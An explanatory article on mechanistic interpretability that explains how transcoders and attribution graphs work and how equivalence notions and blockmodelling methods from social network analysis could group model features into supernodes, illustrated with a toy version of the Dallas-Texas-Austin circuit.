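# Finding functional roles among model features with blockmodels and network equivalence

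## What are features, attribution graphs and supernodes?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the computation inside it. Researchers can now draw the computation behind a single language model response as a graph. The nodes are small units of the model's internal activity, and the links show how strongly one unit influences another. These graphs often have hundreds of nodes, so to make sense of them, researchers group the nodes that seem to do the same job. They have mostly done this by hand.

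Sociologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They wanted to identify people who hold the same position in a hospital, such as ward nurses, from a record of who deals with whom, even if no two ward nurses deal with each other. They developed equivalence methods and blockmodels, which use only the pattern of ties. Researchers might use the same methods to find the units in a language model responsible for refusing a request, or for flattering a user, without first reading what each unit responds to.

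### Neurons, features and transcoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It computes these scores in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation.

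Single neurons are hard to use as nodes because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A link between two such neurons is hard to interpret because nobody can tell which meaning it carries.

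Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed a way round this. A transcoder is a trained stand-in for an MLP layer. It imitates the layer's output, but it does so through a much wider set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the computation in two lines, which in simplified notation read:

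z = σ(E h + b)

m̂ = D z + c

The vector h is the list of numbers that enters the MLP at one token position. Each row of the matrix E is one unit's encoder, the input pattern that switches the unit on. The function σ sets weak matches to zero, so most entries of z are zero, and each remaining entry is the activation of one unit. Each column of D is a unit's decoder, the direction in which that unit pushes the output. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, and m̂ is the approximation to the MLP's true output. During training, the language model stays fixed, and the transcoder's weights change to shrink the gap between m̂ and the true output while keeping few units active.

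A feature is a unit of a model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "Dallas" or text about the law of Texas. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic. About 235 of those features were active on an average token. It was a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This removes a lot of repetition. For example, on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features at the first layer.

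The case for transcoders over plain neurons looks weaker now than it did in 2025. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoders and decoders point in nearly the same directions as a single neuron's input and output weights. Such features are a small part of the dictionary, but in late layers they account for over half of all feature activations. The paper also found that neurons mix meanings mainly when they are weakly active, and that at their strongest activations they are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

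Transcoder features can change between training runs, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to group them. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same kind of transcoder twice. At the smallest size, with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features reappeared in the second run, and about 7,600 of those were the neuron-like ones. A fair part of any graph built on a transcoder might therefore differ after retraining, and groups found in that part would presumably change too. Neurons do not have this problem, and they can serve as nodes directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from neurons and needed only around 200 to account almost fully for how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

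### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a directed, weighted network that shows how input tokens, features and outputs influence one another on a given prompt. To build one, a researcher runs the prompt through the model, records its activations, and then substitutes transcoder features for the MLPs. The resulting replacement model is a rather poor copy on its own. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, it matched the original's most likely next token on about half of their test prompts. They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt by adding back what the transcoder missed at each layer. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no incoming links, so any path traced back to one stops there.

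The next step is to freeze the parts of the model that would make influence hard to define. Attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the divisors in the model's normalisation steps stay at the values they took on this prompt. The path from one feature's output to another feature's input is then linear, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its direct effect on the second. The resulting graph shows what information attention carried to a position but not why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the token "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model had settled on 1945. Some newer graphs include attention units as nodes. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now draws such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B,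 using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

With everything frozen, the weight of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s → t) is its linear effect on the target, that is, how much the target's input rises for each unit of the source's activation. For per-layer transcoders the second factor works out as

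w(s → t) = d(s)ᵀ J e(t)

with d(s) the source's decoder, e(t) the target's encoder, and J a matrix that adds up all the frozen routes between them, through the residual stream and the attention layers. (The raised T only means that d(s) lies on its side for the multiplication.) A cross-layer feature has one such term for every layer it writes to before the target reads, and the terms add up.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its linear effect on a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The link between them then has a weight of 2. If the other links into the "Texas" feature have weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the feature's total input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of the three weights, which is 3. A negative weight means that the source reduces the target's input. Each graph is specific to one prompt because a(s) and the attention patterns inside J change from one prompt to the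 next. In a 2025 review written jointly by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces, the step-by-step logs of one run of a program. How to choose or combine graphs to describe more than one run is a separate problem.

Even a short prompt can give millions of links, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix M, they compute

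B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M holds the direct influence of each node on each other node, M² the influence by way of one intermediate node, and so on, so B covers paths of every length. From B they read off each node's influence on the output tokens, weighted by how probable those tokens are. They keep the most influential nodes until these cover 80 per cent of the total, and then repeat the exercise for links with a threshold of 98 per cent. This typically cuts the nodes tenfold and the links about five-hundredfold. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and the default of 80 per cent left 55. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary, which matters here, since any method that groups nodes by their links has only the links that survived.

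In network science, a node is one of the things in the network, and an edge is a link between two of them. In an attribution graph, a node is usually one feature at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens gives three nodes. A node's degree is the number of its edges, or their summed weight. Attribution graph edges have a direction, so each node has separate incoming and outgoing degrees. A partition assigns every node to exactly one group.

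### The Dallas circuit

The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that completes it with "Austin" might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first retrieve Texas and then the capital of Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) added "Fact:" before the prompt, traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that the model does both.

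On the longer route, features that respond to Dallas activate features that respond to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features the researchers label "say a capital", which raise the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate a set labelled "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". There are also shortcuts, including direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features. Other researchers have since found the Texas step in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons as nodes for Llama.

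Each of those labels stands for several features. "Texas" is a supernode, a set of features in an attribution graph that the researcher treats as one node because they seem to do the same job. The features in a supernode can differ somewhat in meaning. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in the state. The legal meaning hardly matters on this prompt, but it might matter a lot on a question about Texas courts, and the feature might then belong in a different supernode.

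An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so a route in it is still a hypothesis about the original model. The usual test is steering, which means changing the activation of chosen features while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. When Lindsey and colleagues set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

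The researchers fixed their groups before measuring the effects of steering them, which makes the result more convincing. It is good evidence that a Texas step exists and that the group carries it, but much weaker evidence about which features belong in the group. Because the researchers steered whole groups at once, a "Texas" supernode with one extra or missing feature would probably have passed the same test.

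### How people group features, and what it costs

People who build supernodes by hand look first at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then at the output tokens whose scores it raises or lowers. They also use its layer, the token it sits on, and the nodes in the graph that feed it or receive from it. Early layers mostly hold features for particular input words, late layers hold "say X" features, and the features in between are more abstract and take longer to label. The open-source tool released in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows all of this on one screen and lets the user pin nodes and merge them.

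There is no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them sometimes by the contexts that activate them, sometimes by their effects on the output and sometimes by their edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. In general, they wanted the members to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They accepted some imperfect groupings, such as a Michael Jordan supernode that includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

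The activating texts can also mislead. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that these texts and the promoted tokens describe a feature at the position where it is active, so they can miss how it depends on much earlier words or affects much later ones. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because the two occur in similar contexts. They discovered the mistake because they could chart each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which nobody can do for a behavior like refusal.

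Fully annotating an attribution graph takes one to two researcher-hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). The paper takes this figure from Lindsey and colleagues, who say that the overall picture is usually clear within that time and that validation can take longer. They also report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By August 2025, Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. At one to two hours each, annotating 7,000 graphs would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

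Annotators also group only some of a graph's features. In 15 hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, annotators had grouped about 34 features on average, in six or seven supernodes of roughly five features each. Graphs pruned at the setting used for that comparison hold around 585 features. So people name the parts of the mechanism they care about and leave out the rest, whereas a partition has to assign the other 550 or so features to groups as well.

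A supernode also belongs to a single graph. The larger goal is to find feature families, sets of features that each play one functional role across many prompts. This is difficult because the active members of a family change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The "say during" role is spread over many narrower features, and different prompts activate different ones.

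Some hand-made groups are already based partly on how the features are connected. On a prompt containing the word "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered there and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. A program could have found those shared edges without knowing what the features respond to. The researchers also tried automatic methods, including clustering nodes by their edges, but found that none covered all the groupings they needed. However, they wanted groups suited to each particular explanation, which is hard for a clustering algorithm to produce, and methods designed to find nodes with the same role may do better. Can the pattern of connections alone supply all or most of these groups?

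## When do two features play the same role in a network?

The connections in an attribution graph may be able to supply the groups that people draw by hand, but this depends on what counts as being connected in the same way. Sociologists and statisticians have proposed several definitions since 1971, and these can give different groups even on a network of seven nodes. A simplified version of the Dallas circuit shows where the definitions differ.

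Two of the seven nodes are input tokens, "Dallas" and "capital". Features T1 and T2 read "Dallas", which here means only that each has an incoming edge from that token. Features C1 and C2 read "capital". All four features have an edge to the output "Austin":

"Dallas" → T1, T2

"capital" → C1, C2

T1, T2, C1, C2 → "Austin"

Every edge has a weight of 1 for now. The T features respond to Texas, and the C features are "say a capital" features. A researcher who had learned this from the activating texts would draw two supernodes, {T1, T2} and {C1, C2}. We want to know which definitions of "same role" produce these groups from only the edges and their directions.

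### The same ties to the same nodes

Lorrain and White (1971), in *Structural equivalence of individuals in social networks*, gave the strictest definition. Two nodes a and b are structurally equivalent if, for every node x in the network,

a → x exactly when b → x, and x → a exactly when x → b.

Two nodes, a and b, are equivalent if they have the same ties to the same other nodes. Lorrain and White call such nodes "substitutable", since swapping them would leave the network unchanged. Equivalence is easy to check in a table with a row for each node's outgoing ties and a column for its incoming ties, because equivalent nodes have matching rows and matching columns.

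T1 and T2 are structurally equivalent because both have one edge from "Dallas" and one to "Austin". C1 and C2 are also equivalent to each other. T1 and C1 are not equivalent, because only T1 has an edge from "Dallas". Structural equivalence therefore gives the researcher's two supernodes and leaves each remaining node in its own group.

Lorrain and White wrote their definition for networks with several types of tie, and the condition has to hold for each type separately. This is useful for attribution graphs, where an edge can be negative. For example, another feature might read "Dallas" but lower the score of "Austin". It would be equivalent to T1, which raises that score, if the table recorded only whether an edge exists, but not if positive and negative edges counted as two types of tie.

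The result also depends on which nodes are in the graph. Lorrain and White warned against analysing an arbitrary piece of a social system. In their example of a five-person hierarchy, the direct and indirect ties made up 21 distinct types of relation, and removing one person left only five. Pruning an attribution graph can similarly change which features are equivalent. If pruning removed both token nodes from the toy graph, each of the four features would have only an edge to "Austin", so all four would be structurally equivalent. If it removed only the edge from "Dallas" to T2, T1 and T2 would no longer match.

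### The same kinds of ties

Structural equivalence is too strict a criterion for social roles. Borgatti and Everett (1989), in *The class of all regular equivalences*, give the example of two doctors who deal with patients, nurses and suppliers in the same way. The doctors are not structurally equivalent unless they deal with the same individual patients and nurses.

White and Reitz (1983), in *Graph and semigroup homomorphisms on networks of relations*, relaxed the condition. They call a grouping a regular equivalence if, whenever a and b are in the same group,

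- for every c with a → c, there is some d in c's group with b → d;
- for every c with c → a, there is some d in c's group with d → b.

If two doctors are regularly equivalent and one has a nurse, the other must have a nurse too, though it can be a different nurse. The numbers can also differ, so a doctor with two nurses and five patients can be regularly equivalent to a doctor with three nurses and eleven patients.

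The definition is circular because whether a and b belong together depends on how the other nodes are grouped, so several partitions of the same network usually satisfy it. On the toy graph, the researcher's partition is regular, and so is the partition that puts every node in its own group. Regularity requires nodes in the same role to have the same kinds of surroundings. Borgatti and Everett (1994) later argued that this is only half of what people mean by a role, and that nodes with the same kinds of surroundings should also be in the same role. Adding this second requirement rules out arbitrarily splitting T1 from T2, but it still leaves more than one possible partition.

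White and Reitz proved that every network has one coarsest regular equivalence, with the largest possible groups, and their algorithm searches for it. Borgatti and Everett describe a simple way to find it in a directed network. Their method starts with three groups: nodes with no incoming ties, nodes with no outgoing ties, and the rest. It then regroups the nodes by the combination of groups they receive from and send to, and repeats this until nothing changes. On the toy graph, the starting groups are {"Dallas", "capital"}, {"Austin"} and {T1, T2, C1, C2}. The next round changes nothing because each of the four features receives from a token and sends to the output, so the Texas features and the "say a capital" features end up in the same group.

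Automorphic equivalence lies between structural and regular equivalence. An automorphism is a way of reassigning the names of the nodes that leaves every arrow in place, so that

u → v exactly when f(u) → f(v),

where f(u) is the node that takes over u's position. Two nodes are automorphically equivalent if some automorphism carries one to the other. Sparrow (1993), in *A linear algorithm for computing automorphic equivalence classes*, took up this definition from Everett and Borgatti to find people with matching positions in criminal networks, including people in entirely separate organisations. In the toy graph, exchange "Dallas" with "capital", T1 with C1 and T2 with C2, and the picture is the same as before. T1 and C1 are therefore equivalent, and again all four features merge.

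Unlike regular equivalence, automorphic equivalence depends on how many neighbors of each kind a feature has. Suppose a third feature, T3, also takes input from "Dallas" and feeds "Austin". "Dallas" now feeds three features and "capital" only two, so the two can no longer be exchanged, and the T features and C features fall into different classes. The coarsest regular equivalence still puts all five in one class. This makes automorphic equivalence an awkward choice for features, because the number of features that respond to Dallas depends on the size of the transcoder, the training run and the pruning threshold, and none of these should decide whether "Texas" and "say a capital" have the same role.

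Both of these looser definitions merge the Texas feature with the "say a capital" feature because they ignore which particular word each one reads, and nothing else in the arrows distinguishes the two. Treating the two tokens as different kinds of node from the start fixes this. White and Reitz allow for it by adding node attributes to the network as additional relations. Borgatti and Everett add a condition to each round of the search, so that nodes with different attributes can never share a group.

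Splitting the groups afterwards is not enough. If a researcher separates "Dallas" from "capital" in the merged result, the four features still form one group. That partition isn't regular, because T1 receives from the "Dallas" group and C1 does not. If the labels are in place before the first round, the T and C features separate in the next round, and the coarsest regular equivalence is the same partition that structural equivalence gave.

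These labels take almost no work to assign in an attribution graph, since the inputs and outputs are words and nobody has to inspect a feature to know them. But the choice of labels determines how broad the groups will be. Suppose the network also covers the prompt about Oakland, with "Oakland" feeding a California feature that feeds "Sacramento". If every word has its own label, the Texas and California features have different roles. If "Dallas" and "Oakland" are both labeled "city", and "Austin" and "Sacramento" are both labeled "state capital", the Texas and California features share a role. The "say a capital" features don't share that role as long as the word "capital" has a different label from the cities.

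Müller and Brandes (2022), in *The evolution of roles*, turn this into a general definition. They compare nodes by their relationships to groups of neighbours, which the researcher defines in advance. In their example, two people have the same role if they have the same relationships with members of the same professions. This removes the circularity, but for features it requires some human judgement about meaning before any grouping takes place.

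### Equal chances of a tie

The definitions so far require particular ties to exist. *Stochastic blockmodels* (Holland, Laskey and Leinhardt, 1983) instead defines equivalence in terms of probability. It treats the observed network as one draw from a distribution over possible networks. Two nodes are stochastically equivalent if swapping them leaves the probability of every event about the network unchanged.

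The stochastic block model (SBM) is the simplest model with this property. It assigns each node to a group, and for a node i in group r and a different node j in group s it sets

P(i → j) = p(r, s).

The probability of a tie, p(r, s), depends only on the two nodes' groups, r and s, and each tie is independent of the others. If every p(r, s) is 0 or 1, the nodes in a group have the same ties, and the model reduces to an ordinary blockmodel of structurally equivalent nodes. With values in between, two nodes in the same group can have different observed ties even though their tie probabilities are the same.

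Treating p(r, s) as a probability is somewhat awkward for a single attribution graph, because the edges are calculated exactly and are not random. For one prompt, p(r, s) is best read as the fraction of possible edges from group r to group s that are present. Over many prompts, it more naturally means how often features in group r drive features in group s.

Stochastic equivalence is looser than structural equivalence, but it isn't a version of regular equivalence. White and Reitz had already pointed out that no rule about the density of ties between groups can define regular equivalence. For example, if five city tokens each feed their own state feature and no other, five of the 25 possible edges exist. The five state features are regularly equivalent, since each has exactly one city as input. An SBM with one group of cities and one group of state features records only a density of 0.2.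 It would record the same density if all five cities fed one state feature and the other four had no input, so it doesn't capture the fact that every state has its own city. An SBM can still put the state features in one group, because a density of 0.2 is allowed, but it doesn't describe why they belong together.

### A role is not a community

Many common methods group nodes into communities, whose members have more ties with each other than with the rest of the network. Roles differ from communities because nodes can share a role without being tied to each other. T1 and T2, for example, are structurally equivalent but have no edge between them.

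On the toy graph, a search for communities might well return {"Dallas", T1, T2, "Austin"} and {"capital", C1, C2}, which puts six of the eight edges inside a group. These groups follow routes through the circuit and mix tokens with features. The researcher's partition puts no edges inside a group, so it would score very poorly as a set of communities.

Holland and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which nine people form a group of three and a group of six. Everyone names every member of the other group and nobody in their own. If a tie means hostility, the groups are two camps that hate each other, and they are easy to identify even though neither has any ties inside it. De Nicola, Sischka and Kauermann (2020) make the same point in *Mixture Models and Networks*. Community detection typically assumes that ties are more likely within groups than between them, but the SBM doesn't require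 this.

A supernode can still be both a community and a group of features with the same role. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the features in a supernode to promote each other, so many hand-made supernodes probably have internal edges as well as matching edges to the outside. Internal edges would help a community method, but they are a serious problem for the exact equivalences.

### An edge inside the family

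If we add an edge from T1 to T2 in the toy graph, the two features are no longer structurally equivalent, because T1 now feeds a Texas feature and T2 does not. Such an edge appears when a Texas feature in a later layer takes input from one in an earlier layer. A researcher would have little reason to change the supernodes because of it.

Regular equivalence cannot group T1 and T2 either, because T1 feeds T2. If they shared a group, T2 would also have to feed some member of that group, that member would have to feed another, and so on. In a finite network, this chain would eventually have to revisit a node, but an attribution graph has no loops because influence runs only forward through the model. The argument also holds if T1 influences T2 through intermediate features. Structural and automorphic equivalences are special cases of regular equivalence, so none of the three can group two features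 when one feeds the other, which rules out supernodes in which some members promote others.

Edge weights are a second reason exact equivalence fails. Two Texas features will almost never have edges to "Austin" of exactly equal strength, so if the weights count, an exact match is nearly impossible even without internal edges. Müller and Brandes report that interesting exact equivalences are rare in social networks too, where nodes tend to be almost equivalent.

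The usual response is to measure how nearly two nodes match. Write each node's ties as one list of numbers, with its incoming edges first and its outgoing edges after them. Call the lists for two nodes u and v. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of u. A score of 1 means that the two lists are proportional, and 0 means that the nodes have no ties in common or that their shared ties cancel out.

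T1 now has three ties, from "Dallas", to "Austin" and to T2. T2 also has three, from "Dallas", from T1 and to "Austin". They share the ties from "Dallas" and to "Austin", so their similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3) = 2/3, or about 0.67. T1 and C1 share only the tie to "Austin", and C1 has two ties, so their similarity is 1 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.41. C1 and C2 still score 1. Any cut-off between 0.41 and 0.67 recovers the researcher's groups.

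Before the new edge, T1 and T2 scored 1, and T1 and C1 scored 0.5, so the gap has shrunk by almost half. A single internal edge matters less when features have more ties. If two features share k ties and one also feeds the other, with all weights equal, their similarity is k / (k + 1), or about 0.95 for 20 shared ties. Ignoring the edge between the two features being compared would restore the score of T1 and T2 to 1, but this is only a partial fix. If T1 feeds T2 and T3, and T2 feeds T3, then T1 and T3 still score only 2/3, because T1 sends an edge to T2 while T3 receives one from T2.

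Cosine similarity also works with weighted and signed edges. In the original graph, doubling the weight of T2's edge to "Austin" lowers the similarity between T1 and T2 only from 1 to 0.95. T1 has a similarity of 0 to the feature that reads "Dallas" and lowers "Austin" by the same amount that T1 raises it.

An SBM can handle the extra edge from T1 to T2 without a cut-off. Under the researcher's groups, one of the two possible edges between T1 and T2 is present, so the best-fitting probability of an edge within that group is 1/2. Every other pair of groups has either all its possible edges or none. The observed network therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, with one factor for the edge that exists and one for the edge that doesn't. If the four features form one group and the two tokens another, the highest possible probability is about 1 in 8,000, mainly because each token feeds only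 half of the features. The higher probability under the researcher's groups is a reason to separate the T and C features despite the extra edge, even without labels on the tokens. However, the comparison doesn't determine how many groups to use, because putting every node in its own group would raise the probability to 1.

### Which notion fits a feature family?

Approximate structural equivalence seems the right choice for near-duplicate features on one prompt, such as the three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues merged partly because they shared edges. Comparing tie profiles could pick out such a group without labels.

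Cosine similarity would do badly on a role that recurs with different content. The California feature takes input from "Oakland" and feeds "Sacramento", so it shares no ties with T1 in the original graph, and their similarity is 0. The twelve "during" prompts are a milder case, since two "say during" features with the same output but different inputs would share only half their profile. A researcher could first add up each feature's ties by kind, so that the profile records one edge from a city and one edge to a state capital. The Texas and California features would then score 1, but this comparison is much closer to regular equivalence and depends on a good list of kinds.

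So regular equivalence better describes a feature family, if that means one functional role across many prompts. The case against it is practical. The lecture notes *Generalized Vertex Similarities* say that work on automorphic and regular equivalence never led to usable tools for data analysis, and recommend graded similarity instead. That is a little harsh, since *Two algorithms for computing regular equivalence* (Borgatti and Everett, 1993) describes programs that measure how close two nodes are to being regularly equivalent. Still, the toy graph gives some reason for caution, because the coarsest regular equivalence merges too many nodes when there are no labels, and adding one edge stops exact regular equivalence from merging nodes that should be together.

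Stochastic equivalence is a reasonable compromise. It tolerates missing and extra edges, and it can group features that read different members of the same class of inputs. But it treats the remaining pattern as chance, so it may miss a role whose members each have one specific partner.

None of these definitions by itself lets a feature have two roles. White and Reitz encountered this limit when they tried to combine regular equivalence with a rule that any two groups have only one combination of tie types between them. Some networks then had several equally simple groupings that could not be reduced to one, and they concluded that roles can cut across one another, so that nobody has a unique position. The feature for Texas law and government may also have more than one role. A partition that covers both the Dallas prompt and a question about Texas courts has to put the feature in one group,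 even if it does a different job in each.

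## How does a blockmodel find groups of equivalent nodes?

After choosing a definition of equivalence, researchers still have to find the groups. Seven nodes can be partitioned in 877 ways, and an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes has too many partitions to check them all. Researchers instead use three main approaches. They can measure how well the nodes' ties match and cluster the nodes that match best, search for the partition that leaves the fewest exceptions, or fit a probability model such as the SBM. Each approach produces a partition and a small table of how the groups connect, which together make up the blockmodel.

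### The group-to-group table

This example uses the toy graph with the extra edge from T1 to T2, and the groups {"Dallas"}, {"capital"}, {T1, T2}, {C1, C2} and {"Austin"}. Each entry below is the number of edges from the row's group to the column's group, divided by the number that could exist.

| From | {T1, T2} | {C1, C2} | {"Austin"} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {"Dallas"} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {"capital"} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
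| {T1, T2} | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| {C1, C2} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Austin" has no row because it sends no edges, and the two tokens have no columns because they receive none. The entry of 1/2 means that one of the two possible edges inside that group is present, the edge from T1 to T2.

*Role Discovery in Networks* (2014) calls such a table an image matrix and treats it as a smaller network with one node per group. In this example, the smaller network has one path from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "Austin", with a loop on the Texas group. This is close to the diagram Lindsey and colleagues drew by hand. For a graph of 500 features in 20 groups, the table would have at most 400 entries, many of them probably zero.

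The smaller network can show a route that doesn't exist in the original graph. Suppose "Dallas" fed only T1, only T2 fed "Austin", and T1 and T2 had no edge between them. The table would show 1/2 from "Dallas" to the Texas group and 1/2 from the Texas group to "Austin", although no path connects them through that group. Entries of exactly 0 or 1 don't have this problem.

A researcher therefore has to decide how full a block must be before it counts as a connection. A block is the set of possible ties from one group to another, so each entry in the table describes one block. Some early blockmodellers counted any block with at least one tie as a connection. *Advances in Scaling Community Discovery Methods for Signed Graph Networks* (2021) explains that they did so because maintaining a social tie takes effort and having no tie doesn't. This argument doesn't carry over to attribution graphs,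 where a very weak edge takes no effort to maintain and may be kept or removed depending on the pruning threshold.

### Comparing ties and clustering the nodes

The indirect approach clusters nodes by the similarity of their tie lists, rather than searching for blocks in the network itself. It computes this similarity for every pair of nodes, for example with the cosine measure.

Hierarchical clustering is a simple way to do the last step. Every node starts in its own group, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average. On the toy graph, C1 and C2 merge first, at a cosine similarity of 1, followed by T1 and T2 at 0.67. Stopping there gives the researcher's partition. If the procedure continues, the T and C features merge at 0.41.

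CONCOR, short for "convergence of iterated correlations", works in the opposite direction and divides the nodes into smaller and smaller groups. Breiger, Boorman and Arabie published it in 1975. A correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's average from its entries. CONCOR computes the correlation between every pair of tie lists and puts the results in a square table. It then correlates the rows of that table with each other to make a new table, and repeats this step many times. The entries approach +1 or −1 until the nodes fall into two groups, with +1 inside each group and −1 between them. The researcher then applies the procedure to each group.

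On the toy graph, the first split separates the four features from the two tokens and "Austin". The second separates the T features from the C features, and "Austin" from the tokens. This leaves "Dallas" and "capital" together. A third round would separate them, but it would also separate T1 from T2, even though their correlation starts at 0.58. *Empirical Laws for Iterated Correlation Matrices* (Alhajj Hassan, 2025) shows that when there are only two nodes, their correlation goes to −1 in a single step unless they match perfectly. So CONCOR will eventually split any two features that aren't identical, and the result depends heavily on when the researcher stops.

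A proof that the repeated correlations settle from every valid starting table exists only for three nodes. *Local quadratic convergence of iterated correlation matrices* (Alhajj Hassan, 2026) proves that they settle for tables of any size that start close enough to a two-group pattern, and corrects an error in an estimate that Joseph Kruskal made in 1977. Alhajj Hassan also tested thousands of random starting tables with between 3 and 2,000 rows, and found that the number of steps needed did not grow with the size of the table.

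The original version of CONCOR compares only the columns of the tie table, which hold each node's incoming ties. *Network positions in active learning environments in physics* (2020) reports that this version fails if a column contains only zeros. In an attribution graph, every input token and error node has such a column. Including the outgoing ties in each node's list, as in the toy example, solves this problem.

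Spectral clustering begins with the same similarities, but uses them to give each node coordinates. Let S be the table of similarities s(i, j), and let R be a table that has each node's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the diagonal of S also set to zero, the graph Laplacian is

L = R − S

Now give each node i a number x(i). The Laplacian combines these numbers into a single score,

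xᵀ L x = ½ Σ s(i, j) (x(i) − x(j))²

where the sum covers every ordered pair of nodes. The score is low when similar nodes have similar numbers. Giving every node the same number makes it zero but separates nothing, so the method takes the next-best solutions. These are eigenvectors of L, lists of numbers that L only multiplies by a constant, and the ones with the smallest constants above zero are the useful ones. The method uses a few of them as coordinates and groups nodes that lie close together. For the four features of the toy graph on their own, the first useful eigenvector gives T1 and T2 the value 1, and C1 and C2 the value −1.

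Many people apply spectral clustering directly to a network's edges, which tends to find communities. To find roles, S has to measure how similar the nodes' ties are. The method also assumes that no similarity is negative, but two features with opposite effects can have a cosine similarity below zero. The score can then fall below zero too, and the smallest solutions no longer have their usual interpretation. Replacing negative similarities with zero avoids this, but makes opposite features look unrelated.

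Indirect methods are fast and easy to run, and they may well be enough for near-duplicate features. Their main weakness is that the clustering step doesn't check the final table, so even when the similarities form clear clusters, the resulting partition can leave many blocks half full.

### Searching for the fewest exceptions

In 1994, Doreian, Batagelj and Ferligoj introduced generalized blockmodelling, a direct approach that scores each partition on the network itself. Žiberna (2007) describes the procedure in *Generalized Blockmodeling of Valued Networks*. The researcher first chooses which types of ideal block to allow. A null block has no ties, a complete block has every possible tie, and a regular block has at least one tie in each row and each column. For null and complete blocks, the inconsistency of a real block is the number of ties that must be added or removed to match the nearest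 ideal block. A partition's score is the total inconsistency over all its blocks, and the lowest score is best.

If only null and complete blocks are allowed, the researcher's partition of the toy graph has an inconsistency of 1. Every block matches an ideal block exactly except the one inside {T1, T2}. Removing the edge from T1 to T2 would make that block null, and adding an edge from T2 to T1 would make it complete. No other partition into five groups has an inconsistency as low. Placing all four features in one group and both tokens in another raises the inconsistency to 5.

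If the researcher also allows regular blocks, that coarser partition scores 1 as well. Each token feeds some of the features and each feature receives from one of the tokens, so the block between them is a perfect regular block. The method can then cover the network with three groups instead of five with the same score, but it no longer separates Texas from "say a capital", as happened under regular equivalence without labels. The researcher can address this in generalized blockmodelling by specifying where particular blocks must appear. For example, they could require a complete block from "Dallas" to one group of features and a null block from "Dallas" to another.

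Supernodes whose members promote each other score badly on this count, because influence runs only forward and so at most half of the possible edges inside a group can exist. In a group of five features where every earlier one feeds every later one, 10 of the 20 possible edges exist. That gives 10 exceptions whether the ideal is a null or a complete block, even though the pattern is perfectly orderly.

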